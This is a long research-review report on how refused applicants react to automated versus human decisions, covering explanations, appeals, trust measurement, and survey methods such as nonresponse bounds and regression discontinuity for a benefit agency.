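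It is hard to say whether the drop in appeals is good news. The three groups received different explanations, and the press release includes no comparison between correct and mistaken rulings. In the invented benefit case, appeals corrected only 18 of the wrong refusals. That number would fall further if an explanation discouraged wrongly refused applicants from appealing as much as it discouraged everyone else. Testing whether explanations help people spot errors would require a different experiment.

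### Why job seekers want an appeal

People might want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, or because it shows that the organisation takes them seriously. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to separate these explanations. If people value an appeal only for correcting mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. A system that wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants makes three times as many mistakes that an appeal could correct as one that wrongly rejects 10 per cent.

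The researchers used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In September 2026 they reported results from 1,919 US job seekers, who each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose one from each pair. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
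|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Adding a human decision-maker was worth about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The appeal was worth less, but its value hardly depended on the error rate. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 percentage points as negligible, and the plausible range for the change in the appeal's value fit inside an even stricter margin of 3 points. If anything, the value of a human decision-maker fell as errors rose, from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the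 highest, though that pattern depended on the statistical model.

This counts against the idea that people want appeals only to fix errors, but it doesn't rule out a version in which they also consider whether appeals work. Job seekers knew that a human would review a rejection on request, but not how often such reviews succeeded. Someone who reads that a company wrongly rejects 30 per cent of good applicants may well doubt that its appeals are any better, and that doubt could cancel out the greater need for correction. The lowest error rate was also 10 per cent, so nobody was asked how much they would value an appeal in a system that made no mistakes.

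People valued the appeal without knowing whether it worked. This is worrying for a benefit agency, because the agency could gain approval by advertising an appeal that hardly ever changes a decision.

Wang and colleagues also asked about AI hiring in general. On a five-point scale, job seekers rated its legitimacy at 2.85 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. The two answers usually went together, but about 8 per cent doubted that it was legitimate and intended to apply anyway. Job seekers can at least try another employer, whereas someone who needs a benefit usually has only one agency to apply to. The number of applications is therefore even weaker evidence of whether applicants think the agency's system is legitimate.

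The job seekers in this experiment chose a system before any decision was made, and none of them was refused a job. It is easy to value an appeal in the abstract, so their choices are better evidence about what an agency should offer than about how people react to being turned down.

### Losing a vote after talking to an AI

In the April 2026 study *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues had 181 US participants vote on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. After each vote, every participant saw a page announcing that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had simulated these decisions, and no policy depended on them.

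The experiment tested two ways of making the loss easier to accept. One was a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about the participant's life and opinions. The other was an interactive chart of the people the AI had interviewed, arranged by another AI model's predictions of how strongly they would support the proposal. Participants who got the chart opened at least three profiles, which described the person's experiences and included clips of their voice. Some participants got both, some got one and some got neither.

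Among people who had not done the interview, seeing the profiles raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, which was just short of statistical significance (p = .06). This difference fits earlier research suggesting that procedures affect trust more than acceptance, but with so few participants, the two estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

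The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who did not see the profiles. But it also weakened the effect of the profiles on trust. Fulay and colleagues used this model for each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁(interview) + β₂(profiles) + β₃(interview × profiles) + controls

The effect of the profiles is β₂ for people without an interview and β₂ + β₃ for people with one. For trust, β₂ was 0.71 and β₃ was −0.53, so the profiles raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that those people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, an agency that invites applicants to tell their story at length could make a refusal harder to take. The two groups may instead have differed from the start, since the researchers recruited the people without interviews separately, and people who come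 back a week after a long interview may not be typical.

The profiles also misrepresented public opinion, because the researchers selected them to match the simulated decision. Supporters of the minimum wage increase saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This kept the experience similar for everyone, but part of the gain in trust may have come from participants seeing apparent proof that most people disagreed with them. One participant who had wondered whether the percentages were real became convinced that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording among them. The recordings were genuine, but the selection did not reflect the actual balance of opinion. An organisation could use the same method to win trust for a decision that most people opposed.

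The participants in this study lost a vote along with many other supposed voters, as people do in an election, and the AI didn't make the decision.

### Refusals by people and by machines

To find out whether people react differently to an AI's refusal, researchers have to compare it with the same refusal by a human. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, did this with letters from public authorities, which makes their experiment the closest to the invented benefit case. They asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. In the daycare case, a local authority told a mother that it could not offer her child a place. Half the participants saw letters signed by a person, and the other half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

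When the letter gave no reasons, people rated the automated decisions about 0.58 points less fair on a seven-point scale. The next table shows how much different kinds of reasons raised fairness ratings, compared with giving none.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule for such decisions | 0.34 | 0.48 |
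| The rule, and what could have led to a different result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The rule, and the specific cause of this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Specific reasons helped automated decisions most. When the letter gave one, such as a lack of places at the daycare centres the mother had chosen, the difference between human and automated decisions shrank to 0.17 points, though a clear difference remained in the daycare case.

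The first row is less encouraging, because an empty sentence also made decisions seem fairer. Readers learn nothing from being told that an authority followed the applicable regulations, since every authority is supposed to do that. Yet compared with giving a specific reason, including this sentence raised fairness ratings about a quarter as much for automated decisions and nearly half as much for human ones. When a human decided the university application, people rated the letter with the empty sentence about as fair as the letters with specific reasons. An agency that judged its letters by fairness ratings alone might conclude that it didn't need to explain its decisions properly.

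*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes an earlier pair of experiments using three stories in which a man called John Smith always loses. He is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the researchers described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John could speak to the decision-maker at a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. For the algorithm, a hearing meant talking to a computer that transcribed John's speech.

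The first experiment had 1,710 US participants, and the second, which used only the bail story, had 5,086. In the second, people rated the algorithm 0.58 points less fair than the human on a seven-point scale. A hearing added 0.29 points and understandable reasoning added 0.30, and neither effect differed reliably between human and machine. The two effects together roughly equal the gap, so people should find an algorithm that offers both about as fair as a human who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". However, a human court can also offer hearings and clear reasoning, and the algorithm would then be rated less fair again.

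Marketing researchers have compared refusals with acceptances, which Chen and colleagues could not do because John never won. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) ran ten studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them, for instance after evaluating an application. People reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, but the difference was smaller for rejections. Penn Today described customers as "equally unhappy" with humans and machines when the news is bad.

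The researchers' explanation is that people take credit for good news and blame someone else for bad news. It is easier to feel flattered when a person has chosen you. Co-author Stefano Puntoni explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms* that after a rejection, people protect their self-worth by blaming the decision-maker, whether that is a person or an algorithm.

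A year later, in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human* (2023), Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek found that customers responded better to a worse-than-expected offer, and were more likely to buy, when it came from an AI rather than a human. This may not hold for decisions people can't walk away from, since a disappointed customer can shop elsewhere.

These results are not fully consistent. Henning and Langenbach, writing after both marketing papers, still found that people thought automated decisions less fair, including a decision to refuse a daycare place. One likely reason is that their participants, like those of Chen and colleagues, judged what happened to someone else. An observer has no self-worth to protect and can calmly consider which decision-maker seems more suitable. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Langer and Landers, which found that people targeted by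 a decision react differently from observers. The studies also used different questions, and a customer can be just as annoyed with a machine as with a person while still thinking the machine was a worse way to decide.

If the benefit agency surveys the general public, it may therefore overestimate how much refused applicants object to automation itself. It could also miss complaints that only refused applicants would have.

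### Why people might resent a machine less, or more

A refusal from a human official can feel personal, because the applicant may suspect the official of prejudice, a bad mood or simple dislike. People are less likely to suspect a computer program of these things. Garvey and colleagues found that customers saw weaker intentions, whether selfish or kind, behind an AI's offers, and that this explained their milder reactions. Chen and colleagues recount that in 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato thought people might see the law as more impartial if computers took over some of judges' work, provided that nobody had programmed the computers to be biased.

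On the other hand, a machine may seem unable to listen. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that the defining feature of a court is that people can present evidence and arguments to someone who will decide based on them. If a machine can't respond to reasons, there is little point in arguing with it. An applicant might feel the same about a form with no box for the fact that makes her case unusual.

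The experiments give this second explanation less support than one might expect. Chen and colleagues found that doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between human and algorithm than doubts about whether John had a voice or whether the judge understood him. People also thought a hearing before an algorithm was better than no hearing, and Fulay's participants felt more heard after talking to an AI. The analysis by Chen and colleagues was exploratory, and they did not vary these beliefs independently. Still, it suggests that an agency might reassure people more by publishing evidence of accuracy than by making its system sound sympathetic.

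Less resentment would not by itself make an automated system more legitimate. An applicant who isn't angry because nobody seems to have chosen to refuse her has overlooked the officials who set the income limit, decided which records the system would check and approved its use. In Robodebt, officials made the unlawful decision to treat averaged income as proof of a debt, and someone who blamed "the computer" would have underestimated their responsibility.

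Resentment can also be useful, because a person who thinks an official has treated her unfairly has a reason to complain, and her complaint may expose a mistake. If automation makes people calmer without making decisions more accurate, mistakes may go uncorrected for longer. People may also be calm only because they are resigned, so a survey needs separate questions about anger, acceptance and whether the agency has a right to use the system.

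### From imagined losses to real ones

Studies of people with real cases are scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice*, a 2026 review of the evidence, identified no study of how an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system affected people whose own cases went through it. Existing evaluations looked at the experience of the people operating the systems. The experiments above fill some of that gap, but none recorded what people did after losing something that mattered to them. McEwen and Maiman did this in Maine by checking whether defendants had paid.

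Asking participants to imagine being turned down, rather than studying people who actually were, could distort the results. Participants read the explanation because researchers put it in front of them, but a real applicant may never read it. An imaginary appeal takes no time and carries no risk, so participants probably overstate how likely they are to appeal. A real applicant also knows her own circumstances and may notice that the explanation gets them wrong, so an explanation that reassures a participant with an invented case could make her angrier.

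These effects are also larger than the Swedish ones when measured on the same scale. A seven-point scale spans six points, so dividing these figures by six converts them to the Swedish scale of 0 to 1. On that scale, the court explanations reduced the intention to appeal by 0.13 to 0.16, and specific reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by 0.20. In Sweden, changing the procedure raised acceptance by an average of 0.04.

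The difference is probably partly because most people would consider it wrong for a court to give no explanation at all, whereas the Swedish procedures being compared were mostly respectable. The measures also differ, and a decision can seem much fairer without becoming much more acceptable. In the Swedish railway station experiment, each one-unit increase in perceived fairness was associated with a 0.378-unit increase in acceptance. If the same held for automated refusals, giving specific reasons would raise acceptance by about 0.08 (0.20 × 0.378). This is a rough guess because the correlation comes from a different kind of decision.

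The benefit agency could use 0.08 as an optimistic estimate of the effect when planning its own test of a better letter. Under the same assumptions as before, it would need about 225 answers from each half of the refused applicants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the agency's current letters already give a one-line reason, the improvement is likely to be smaller and it will need more answers.

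## Surveying the people who lost

The benefit agency turns down real applicants every week, so it can survey them instead of asking people to imagine being refused. For the results to be useful, it has to start surveying before it decides the applications, ask about several attitudes separately, and allow for the people who never reply. If it ignores those people, it could report that 70 per cent of refused applicants kept their trust when the true figure might be 29 per cent.

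### Deciding who lost

The agency should use its own records to identify who lost, since applicants who call a result "fair" or "favourable" may only mean that they agree with it. For each person, it can divide the amount granted by the amount applied for. A full award scores 1, half the benefit 0.5 and a refusal 0.

People with partial awards need their own group. Their trust will probably fall between the winners' and the losers', so adding them to either group would make the gap look smaller. People who win on appeal should stay in the losing group, with the appeal noted. If the agency moved them to the winners, its later surveys of losers would include only people whose refusals stood.

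A partial award can also feel like a loss, depending on what the person expected or compares it with. Kosec and Mo (2022), in *Does Relative Deprivation Condition the Effects of Social Protection Programs*, studied a cash benefit in rural Pakistan and suggested that people who feel poor compare their situation with what it would have been had the state decided the other way. To people who make that comparison, a refusal feels like losing money they never had. To learn what applicants will compare the decision with, the agency can ask them beforehand how much they expect to get and how likely they think it is.

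### When to ask

Measuring whether people keep their trust requires surveying the same people at least twice, once before the ruling and once after. Many well-designed studies lack the first survey. *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges* measured litigants' stakes, state of mind and ways of coping with uncertainty before the hearing, but measured trust only afterwards, so it can't show whether anyone's trust rose or fell. By contrast, *Maintaining Allegiance toward Political Authorities* (Tyler, Casper and Fisher, 1989) used a panel of felony defendants in three cities, which made it possible to take their earlier attitudes into account. It found that fair treatment influenced what defendants concluded about law and government even when the stakes were very high.

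The timing of the first survey determines what the measured change in trust includes. If the agency surveys people before they apply, the change reflects both the application process and the ruling, but if it surveys them after they apply, any frustration with the form is already in the baseline. An automated system may decide within seconds, which leaves no time for a survey between the application and the ruling. Applicants surveyed while filling in the form may suspect that their answers will affect the ruling and claim more trust than they feel. Their trust would then seem to fall further than it did.

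The agency should survey people again within a few weeks, while they remember the letter, and once more after about six months. By then the 90 days for appealing have passed, and people no longer have a pending appeal to be hopeful about.

The two later surveys may give different results. Ambrose and Cropanzano (2003), in *A Longitudinal Analysis Of Organizational Fairness*, surveyed university staff three times over two years about tenure and promotion decisions. Before the decisions and soon after them, the perceived fairness of the procedure influenced staff attitudes most. A year later, the perceived fairness of the outcome had the most influence. This is some evidence against the idea that good procedures matter mainly in the long run. It may not apply to the agency's applicants, because staff live with a tenure decision every working day, while a refused applicant may never deal with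 the agency again. Still, if the agency ran only an early survey, it could overestimate the lasting effect of a considerate letter.

### Keeping the questions separate

People who lose can think a decision is bad and still be willing to accept it. In a Swedish experiment, 481 people imagined that their municipality had decided against them on whether to ban begging. *Pre-treatment measures and experimental vignette*, part of the study's supplement, lists their answers on seven-point scales. When asked about the decision itself, 315 people gave it a 3 or lower and 166 gave it a 4 or higher. But 213 rated their willingness to accept and comply with it at 5 or higher. At least 47 people were therefore willing to accept a decision they thought was bad, and a survey that asked only about the decision itself would have missed them.

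The same experiment shows how asking only about fairness could mislead an agency. Some participants read that the leader of a losing party called the decision wrong but said that this is what living in a democracy is like. According to *Effects on losers*, another part of the supplement, this message raised losers' fairness ratings by 0.88 points, nearly as much as the 0.93-point gap between winners and losers. It raised their willingness to accept the decision by only 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant.

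Published questions are a good starting point, but several have faults that matter when the respondents have lost.

| Attitude | Published wording | Fault | Possible wording for the benefit agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I am confident that the judge has taken the right decision" | Asks about the ruling, so losers score lower even if they trust the judge | "I would trust this system to decide my next application" |
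| Acceptance | "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" | Asks two questions at once, and a refused applicant has nothing to comply with | "I am willing to let this decision stand" |
| Fairness | "The judge who handled my case was competent" | Competence is also a reason for trust | "I had a chance to explain my circumstances" |
| View of the outcome | "I find this outcome fair" | Mixes the result with a moral judgement when averaged with "I have the feeling I won this case" | "How close was the decision to what you hoped for?" |

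The trust item in the first row is one of six that Grootelaar and van den Bos averaged into a trust score. Suppose a winner and a loser trust the judge equally, but the loser marks this item three points lower because she thinks the ruling was wrong. Her average is then half a point lower (3 ÷ 6), so she appears to trust the judge less than the winner does. Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a scale, would not reveal this problem. It measures how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate, and it was 0.92 out of a possible 1 for the Dutch trust scale. But a question about the ruling can correlate strongly with the others because winners score high on all of them.

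Alpha is better at exposing a confusing question. When Fulay and colleagues measured whether people felt heard after losing a simulated vote, alpha was only 0.55. They traced the low value to an item on whether the proposals had ignored the participant's views and experiences, which they suspected was poorly worded. Participants had to disagree with a negative statement to express a positive view.

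Even when a scale has a high alpha, its average can hide differences between questions. Five questions in that study measured willingness to abide by decisions, with an alpha of 0.93. Among people who had not done the AI interview, seeing other participants' profiles raised willingness to abide by the specific decisions by 0.88 points, but raised agreement that they would adhere to decisions "even if I disagreed" by only 0.14. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The second question is closer to what losers' consent means, so the agency should look at the answers to each question as well as the average.

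The order of the questions also matters. Kosec and Mo asked people in Pakistan for their household income just before asking about government. Half saw a list in which the lowest bracket went up to 12,500 rupees a month, and 73 per cent of them had to choose it. The others saw much lower brackets and were spread fairly evenly across them. Receiving the benefit raised support for the political system by 16 percentage points among those the first list had made feel poor, but made little difference among the rest. The evidence that the two effects differed was weak (p = 0.10 on a one-sided test), but the agency can easily avoid the risk by asking about income last.

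### Whether the scale works the same way for everyone

Winners and losers may use the same scale differently, and so may people who answer in different languages. Researchers call the absence of such differences *measurement invariance*. They test for it with a model of each answer:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when a person's underlying trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer at a fixed reference level of trust. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out three levels of invariance. At the lowest, the same questions measure the attitude in every group. If the loadings are also equal across groups, researchers can compare relationships, such as how strongly trust rises with perceived fairness. To compare average scores, they need equal intercepts as well. The Dutch question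 about the right decision would probably not have equal intercepts, since losers would give lower answers than winners with the same trust.

To run the test, researchers force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal, and check how much worse the model fits each time. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) accepted equal loadings if CFI, a fit index that runs from 0 to 1, changed by less than 0.02, and equal intercepts if it changed by less than 0.01. The paper also set limits on two other indices. These limits are conventions, and a scale that passes can still contain a small bias.

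A scale that fails a test of comparability between groups may still be usable. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) describes a method that assumes a few "anchor" questions work the same way in every group and lets the others differ. The comparison of group averages depends on those anchors. For the benefit agency, willingness to trust the system with a future application is a more plausible anchor than agreement with the ruling. But if losers answer the anchor question differently for some reason other than trust, the comparison will be biased.

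### Working out what changed

Suppose the agency surveys its applicants before and after the ruling, and their average trust on a seven-point scale is as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| Losers | 4.8 | 4.0 | −0.8 |

The simplest comparison is the gap after the ruling, which is 5.6 − 4.0 = 1.6 points. It includes 0.2 points that existed before anyone knew the result, perhaps because people with stronger cases were more optimistic. The difference in changes removes this earlier gap:

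difference in changes = (winners after − winners before) − (losers after − losers before)

Trust rose by 0.6 points among winners and fell by 0.8 among losers, so the difference is 0.6 − (−0.8) = 1.4 points. This estimates the effect of losing instead of winning, provided trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. It doesn't measure the damage the refusals did, because 0.6 of the 1.4 points come from winners thinking better of the agency.

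The losers' own fall of 0.8 isn't a reliable measure of that damage either. If a newspaper scandal lowered everyone's trust by 0.3 between the surveys, the refusals would account for only 0.5 of the losers' fall, and the awards would have raised winners' trust by 0.9. The difference between the two groups would still be 1.4. The agency could detect such a general shift by surveying people who are still waiting for a decision.

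Trust retention uses the same two surveys but counts people instead of averaging their scores:

trust retention = losers who trusted the system before and still trust it after ÷ losers who trusted it before

The agency should decide in advance what counts as trusting, such as an answer of 5 or more. Someone who usually hovers between 4 and 5 may, by chance, answer 5 in the first survey and 4 in the second, and the calculation excludes people who happen to move the other way. Some trust would therefore appear to be lost even if the agency had decided nothing. The agency can roughly estimate how much by calculating retention for people still waiting for a decision.

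### People just above and below a cut-off

Losers may differ from winners in ways that affect how their trust changes. A *regression discontinuity design* deals with this by comparing people just on either side of a cut-off. An applicant whose income is slightly over the limit probably has much in common with one slightly under it, but only one gets the benefit. If trust jumps at the limit, the decision is the likely cause. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) explains the basic "sharp" version, in which a single cut-off determines who gets what, without exception.

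Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, came close to this ideal with a Uruguayan anti-poverty benefit. A formula predicted each household's income from characteristics such as education and housing, and households below a set score received the benefit. The researchers surveyed households near that score about eighteen months after the programme began and asked whether the government was worse than, the same as or better than the previous one. They estimated this equation:

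yᵢ = β₀ + β₁·1(Nᵢ < 0) + f₁(Nᵢ) + 1(Nᵢ < 0)·f₂(Nᵢ) + uᵢ

Here yᵢ is a household's support for the government and Nᵢ is its score minus the cut-off. The term 1(Nᵢ < 0) equals 1 for eligible households and 0 for the rest. The functions f₁ and f₂ let support vary gradually with the score on each side of the cut-off, and β₁ is the jump at the cut-off. Support was about 91 per cent just below the cut-off and 77 per cent just above it. The jump was 11 to 14 percentage points across versions of the equation. The published version, *Government transfers and political support* (2011), reports a jump of 11 to 13 points.

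A jump like this could reflect gratitude among recipients or bitterness among refused households. Manacorda and colleagues used a national opinion survey to predict how much confidence each household would have had in the president without the programme. Refused households were close to the prediction and recipients were well above it, which points to gratitude. But the prediction used only a few characteristics, such as age, schooling and car ownership, so this evidence is suggestive at best. In Pakistan, by contrast, Kosec and Mo found that among people led to feel poor, most of the difference came from lower support among those without the benefit. They warn against treating refused people as a neutral control group. In both countries, a survey before the ruling would have helped to separate the two reactions.

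The Pakistani cut-off was also less strict, because some households above it qualified through exceptions for disability, old age or many children. Receipt of the benefit jumped by about 59 percentage points at the cut-off, compared with 99 in Uruguay. In this "fuzzy" version of the design, researchers divide the jump in attitudes by the jump in receipt. Kosec and Mo's overall estimate of 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, therefore reflects a jump in support of just under 5 points.

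The design fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. Applicants who know the income limit for a benefit might underreport their earnings, and an unusual number of incomes just under the limit would be a warning sign. Manacorda and colleagues found no such bunching in their Uruguayan data. Households could hardly have manipulated their scores, because researchers wrote the formula months after collecting the data. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes another check, which is to look for jumps at made-up cut-offs where nothing should happen. Manacorda and colleagues tried 30 alternatives, and the true cut-off fitted the data best.

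Comparing people just under and just over the benefit agency's income limit can show how losing affects people near that limit. Refusals just over the limit are correct under the rules, so the comparison doesn't cover people whom the system refused by mistake. It also can't isolate the effect of automation, because the same system decided the cases on both sides.

### Assigning people to an AI or a human

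To find out how much of the losers' fall comes from the AI process, the agency has to know how far trust would have fallen if human officials had refused them. It could send applications at random to the automated system or to officials who apply the same rules. Suppose trust falls by 0.8 among losers under the AI process and by 0.5 among losers under the human one:

effect of the AI process = −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3

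The AI process then accounts for only 0.3 points of the AI group's fall. The other 0.5 would have happened anyway, because of disappointment with a refusal or anything else that affected both groups. If the agency reported 0.8 as the effect of the AI, its figure would be more than two and a half times the actual effect.

Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants comparable, but the losers in each group may still differ. Suppose the system refuses 40 per cent of applicants and the officials only 30 per cent. The system's losers then include people an official would have approved, who may have more reason to be angry. One solution is to have both the system and an official decide every application, randomly choose which decision takes effect, and compare only the people both refused. The agency then has to report separately on the cases where they disagreed, because those are the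 cases in which switching to AI changes who loses.

The 0.3-point difference also reflects everything else that differs between the two processes. If the system answers in a day and the officials take six weeks, the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of speed unless the agency delays the system's letters. Detecting a difference this small also requires a fairly large study. If individual changes in trust have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the agency needs about 400 people who lost in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

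### People who do not reply

In a pilot survey of 400 people whom the system later refused, 240 said beforehand that they trusted it. After the ruling, 100 of those 240 replied to a second survey, and 70 of them still trusted the system. The agency reports a retention rate of 70 per cent, but it doesn't know whether the 140 who didn't reply still trust the system.

If none of the 140 still trust the system, true retention is 70 ÷ 240, or 29 per cent. If all of them do, it is 210 ÷ 240, or 88 per cent. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply this reasoning to election polls. The general formula, adapted to the agency's survey, is:

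retention = (retention among repliers × share who reply) + (retention among non-repliers × share who do not)

The survey measures every quantity except retention among people who do not reply, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is therefore as wide as the share of people who do not reply, which here is 58 percentage points.

A larger survey doesn't narrow this range. With 100 replies, the usual margin of error is about 9 points either way. If the agency surveyed ten times as many people and got the same pattern of answers, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, but the range would still be 29 to 88 per cent.

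Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the middle of the range if nothing is known about the people who didn't reply, because this keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be. In the pilot that would be 58 per cent. Their measure of total error combines sampling error with the worst case for non-response:

total margin of error = ½ × √(r² ÷ N + (1 − r)²)

Here *r* is the share who reply and *N* is the number of replies. With *r* = 100 ÷ 240 and *N* = 100, the total margin is about 29 points, almost all of it from non-response.

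The worst-case range can be too wide to be useful on its own. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 *New York Times* and Siena College poll that called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4 per cent. The poll reported a margin of 2.8 points, but the range of possible results covers nearly 99 points. Nobody believes that all the missing voters supported one candidate, so pollsters make assumptions about them. The range still shows how much the result depends on those assumptions.

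The agency might assume, for example, that people who don't reply trust it no more than people who do. In the Maine small claims courts, the defendants whose views were missing were also the least likely to pay in full, which gives this assumption some support. The possible range is then 29 to 70 per cent, with the reported figure at the top. Alternatively, the agency can work out what would have to be true for a claim to hold. For at least half of the losers to have kept their trust, at least 50 of the 140 people who didn't reply must have kept theirs.

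Pollsters usually deal with non-response by *weighting*. If young applicants rarely reply, each young person who does reply counts for more. This works only if the young people who reply think like those who don't. Someone who has given up on the agency may be the same age as someone who hasn't, so weighting by age won't capture her view. Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work showing that weighting can even make the bias worse. Official statistics have the same weakness. In *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, Manski (2016) observes that government agencies commonly publish single figures and rely on weights and filled-in answers that assume non-response is random within groups.

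It helps to record why each person is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a survey of HIV in Malawi, treating people who had moved away differently from other non-respondents. If moving is unrelated to how people would have answered, researchers can leave the movers out. If 60 of the agency's 140 missing people had moved, leaving them out would give a range of 70 ÷ 180 to 150 ÷ 180, or 39 to 83 per cent. But a person may have moved because the refusal left her unable to pay the rent, in which case the assumption is wrong.

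A more reliable way to narrow the range is to choose at random some of the people who did not respond and try hard to reach them by phone or in person. If the agency reached all of a random 40 and 16 still trusted the system, it could estimate that 56 of the 140 did. Overall retention would be (70 + 56) ÷ 240, or about 53 per cent. With only 40 people, that estimate is rough, but it is based on answers from people the original survey missed.

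Replacing people who don't respond with willing substitutes is less helpful. In Uruguay, 36 per cent of the original households didn't respond, and the survey team interviewed others with similar scores. Non-response was about equally common on both sides of the cut-off, which makes the comparison between the two sides more credible but doesn't show that the overall level of support was measured correctly.

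### Which way the errors point

Some faults usually make the agency look better than it should, while others can work in either direction.

| Fault | Likely effect on reported trust retention |
|---|---|
| The agency runs the survey itself | Too high, because people soften their criticism |
| Losers fear reprisal after the ruling | Too high |
| Applicants fear that the first survey will affect their case | Too low, because some never had the trust they claimed |
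| Applicants expected little to begin with | High retention may cover only a few people |
| Disillusioned people leave or stop replying | Too high |
| Groups start with different levels of trust | Either direction |

Grootelaar and van den Bos told litigants that their study was independent of the court and that only university researchers would see the answers. In Uruguay, where recipients might have praised the government to protect their payments, interviewers named only the university and left questions about the programme until the end. Recipients' higher support lasted after the programme had finished, when they no longer had payments to protect. The agency should not copy the part of the Uruguayan introduction that told people their names came at random from a list of neighbours, without mentioning that the researchers had chosen households that had applied for the benefit. An outside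 survey team can protect applicants' answers and still tell them honestly where it got their names.

Fear can also distort the measured gap in trust between winners and losers. The gap looks too large if winners exaggerate their trust to keep a benefit, and too small if losers exaggerate theirs because they plan to apply again. Kosec and Mo checked whether people felt obliged to praise the government. On six of seven questions, more people chose one of the two lowest answers than one of the two highest. This shows that many people were willing to criticise, but others may still have held back.

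A high retention rate can hide low initial trust, even if everyone answers honestly. If only 10 per cent of applicants trust an agency before it refuses them, and 90 per cent of those still trust it afterwards, the agency has kept the trust of just 9 in every 100 refused applicants. It should therefore publish the share who trusted it beforehand alongside its retention rate.

Different starting points can also make equal changes look unequal. Suppose everyone in one group falls from 6 to 5 on the trust scale and everyone in another falls from 5 to 4. If 5 is the lowest score that counts as trust, the first group's retention is 100 per cent and the second group's is zero. The average change avoids that problem, but people who start near the bottom of the scale have little room to fall. If the agency compares regions, language groups or age groups, it needs to show each group's starting scores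 and average change as well as its retention.

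## Reading appeal rates from courts and public agencies

Unlike a survey, an agency's appeals records cover every refusal. But an appeal comes at the end of several steps, and a wrongly refused applicant can drop out at any of them. The appeal rate therefore depends on the refusal letter, the appeal form and the applicant's savings as well as the quality of the decisions.

### Five steps from refusal to appeal

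*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, gives the standard account of how complaints arise. A person first perceives that something has harmed her (naming), then holds somebody responsible (blaming), then asks for a remedy (claiming). Many harms never reach the claiming stage.

For a refused applicant, the path has five steps. She has to notice the decision, think it wrong, know that she can appeal, be able to afford it, and expect some chance of success. Suppose the benefit agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. These invented figures show how many people remain after each step:

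| | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Received a refusal | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Noticed it | 900 | 8,100 |
| Thought it was wrong | 600 | 540 |
| Knew they could appeal | 450 | 405 |
| Could afford the time and cost | 300 | 270 |
| Expected some chance, and appealed | 200 | 180 |

Of the people wrongly refused, 20 per cent appeal, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The difference arises entirely at the second step, when people judge whether the refusal was wrong, because the other four steps remove the same proportion of both groups. Even at the second step, a third of the wrongly refused people who noticed the letter believe the refusal was right, perhaps because a one-line reason gives them nothing to check.

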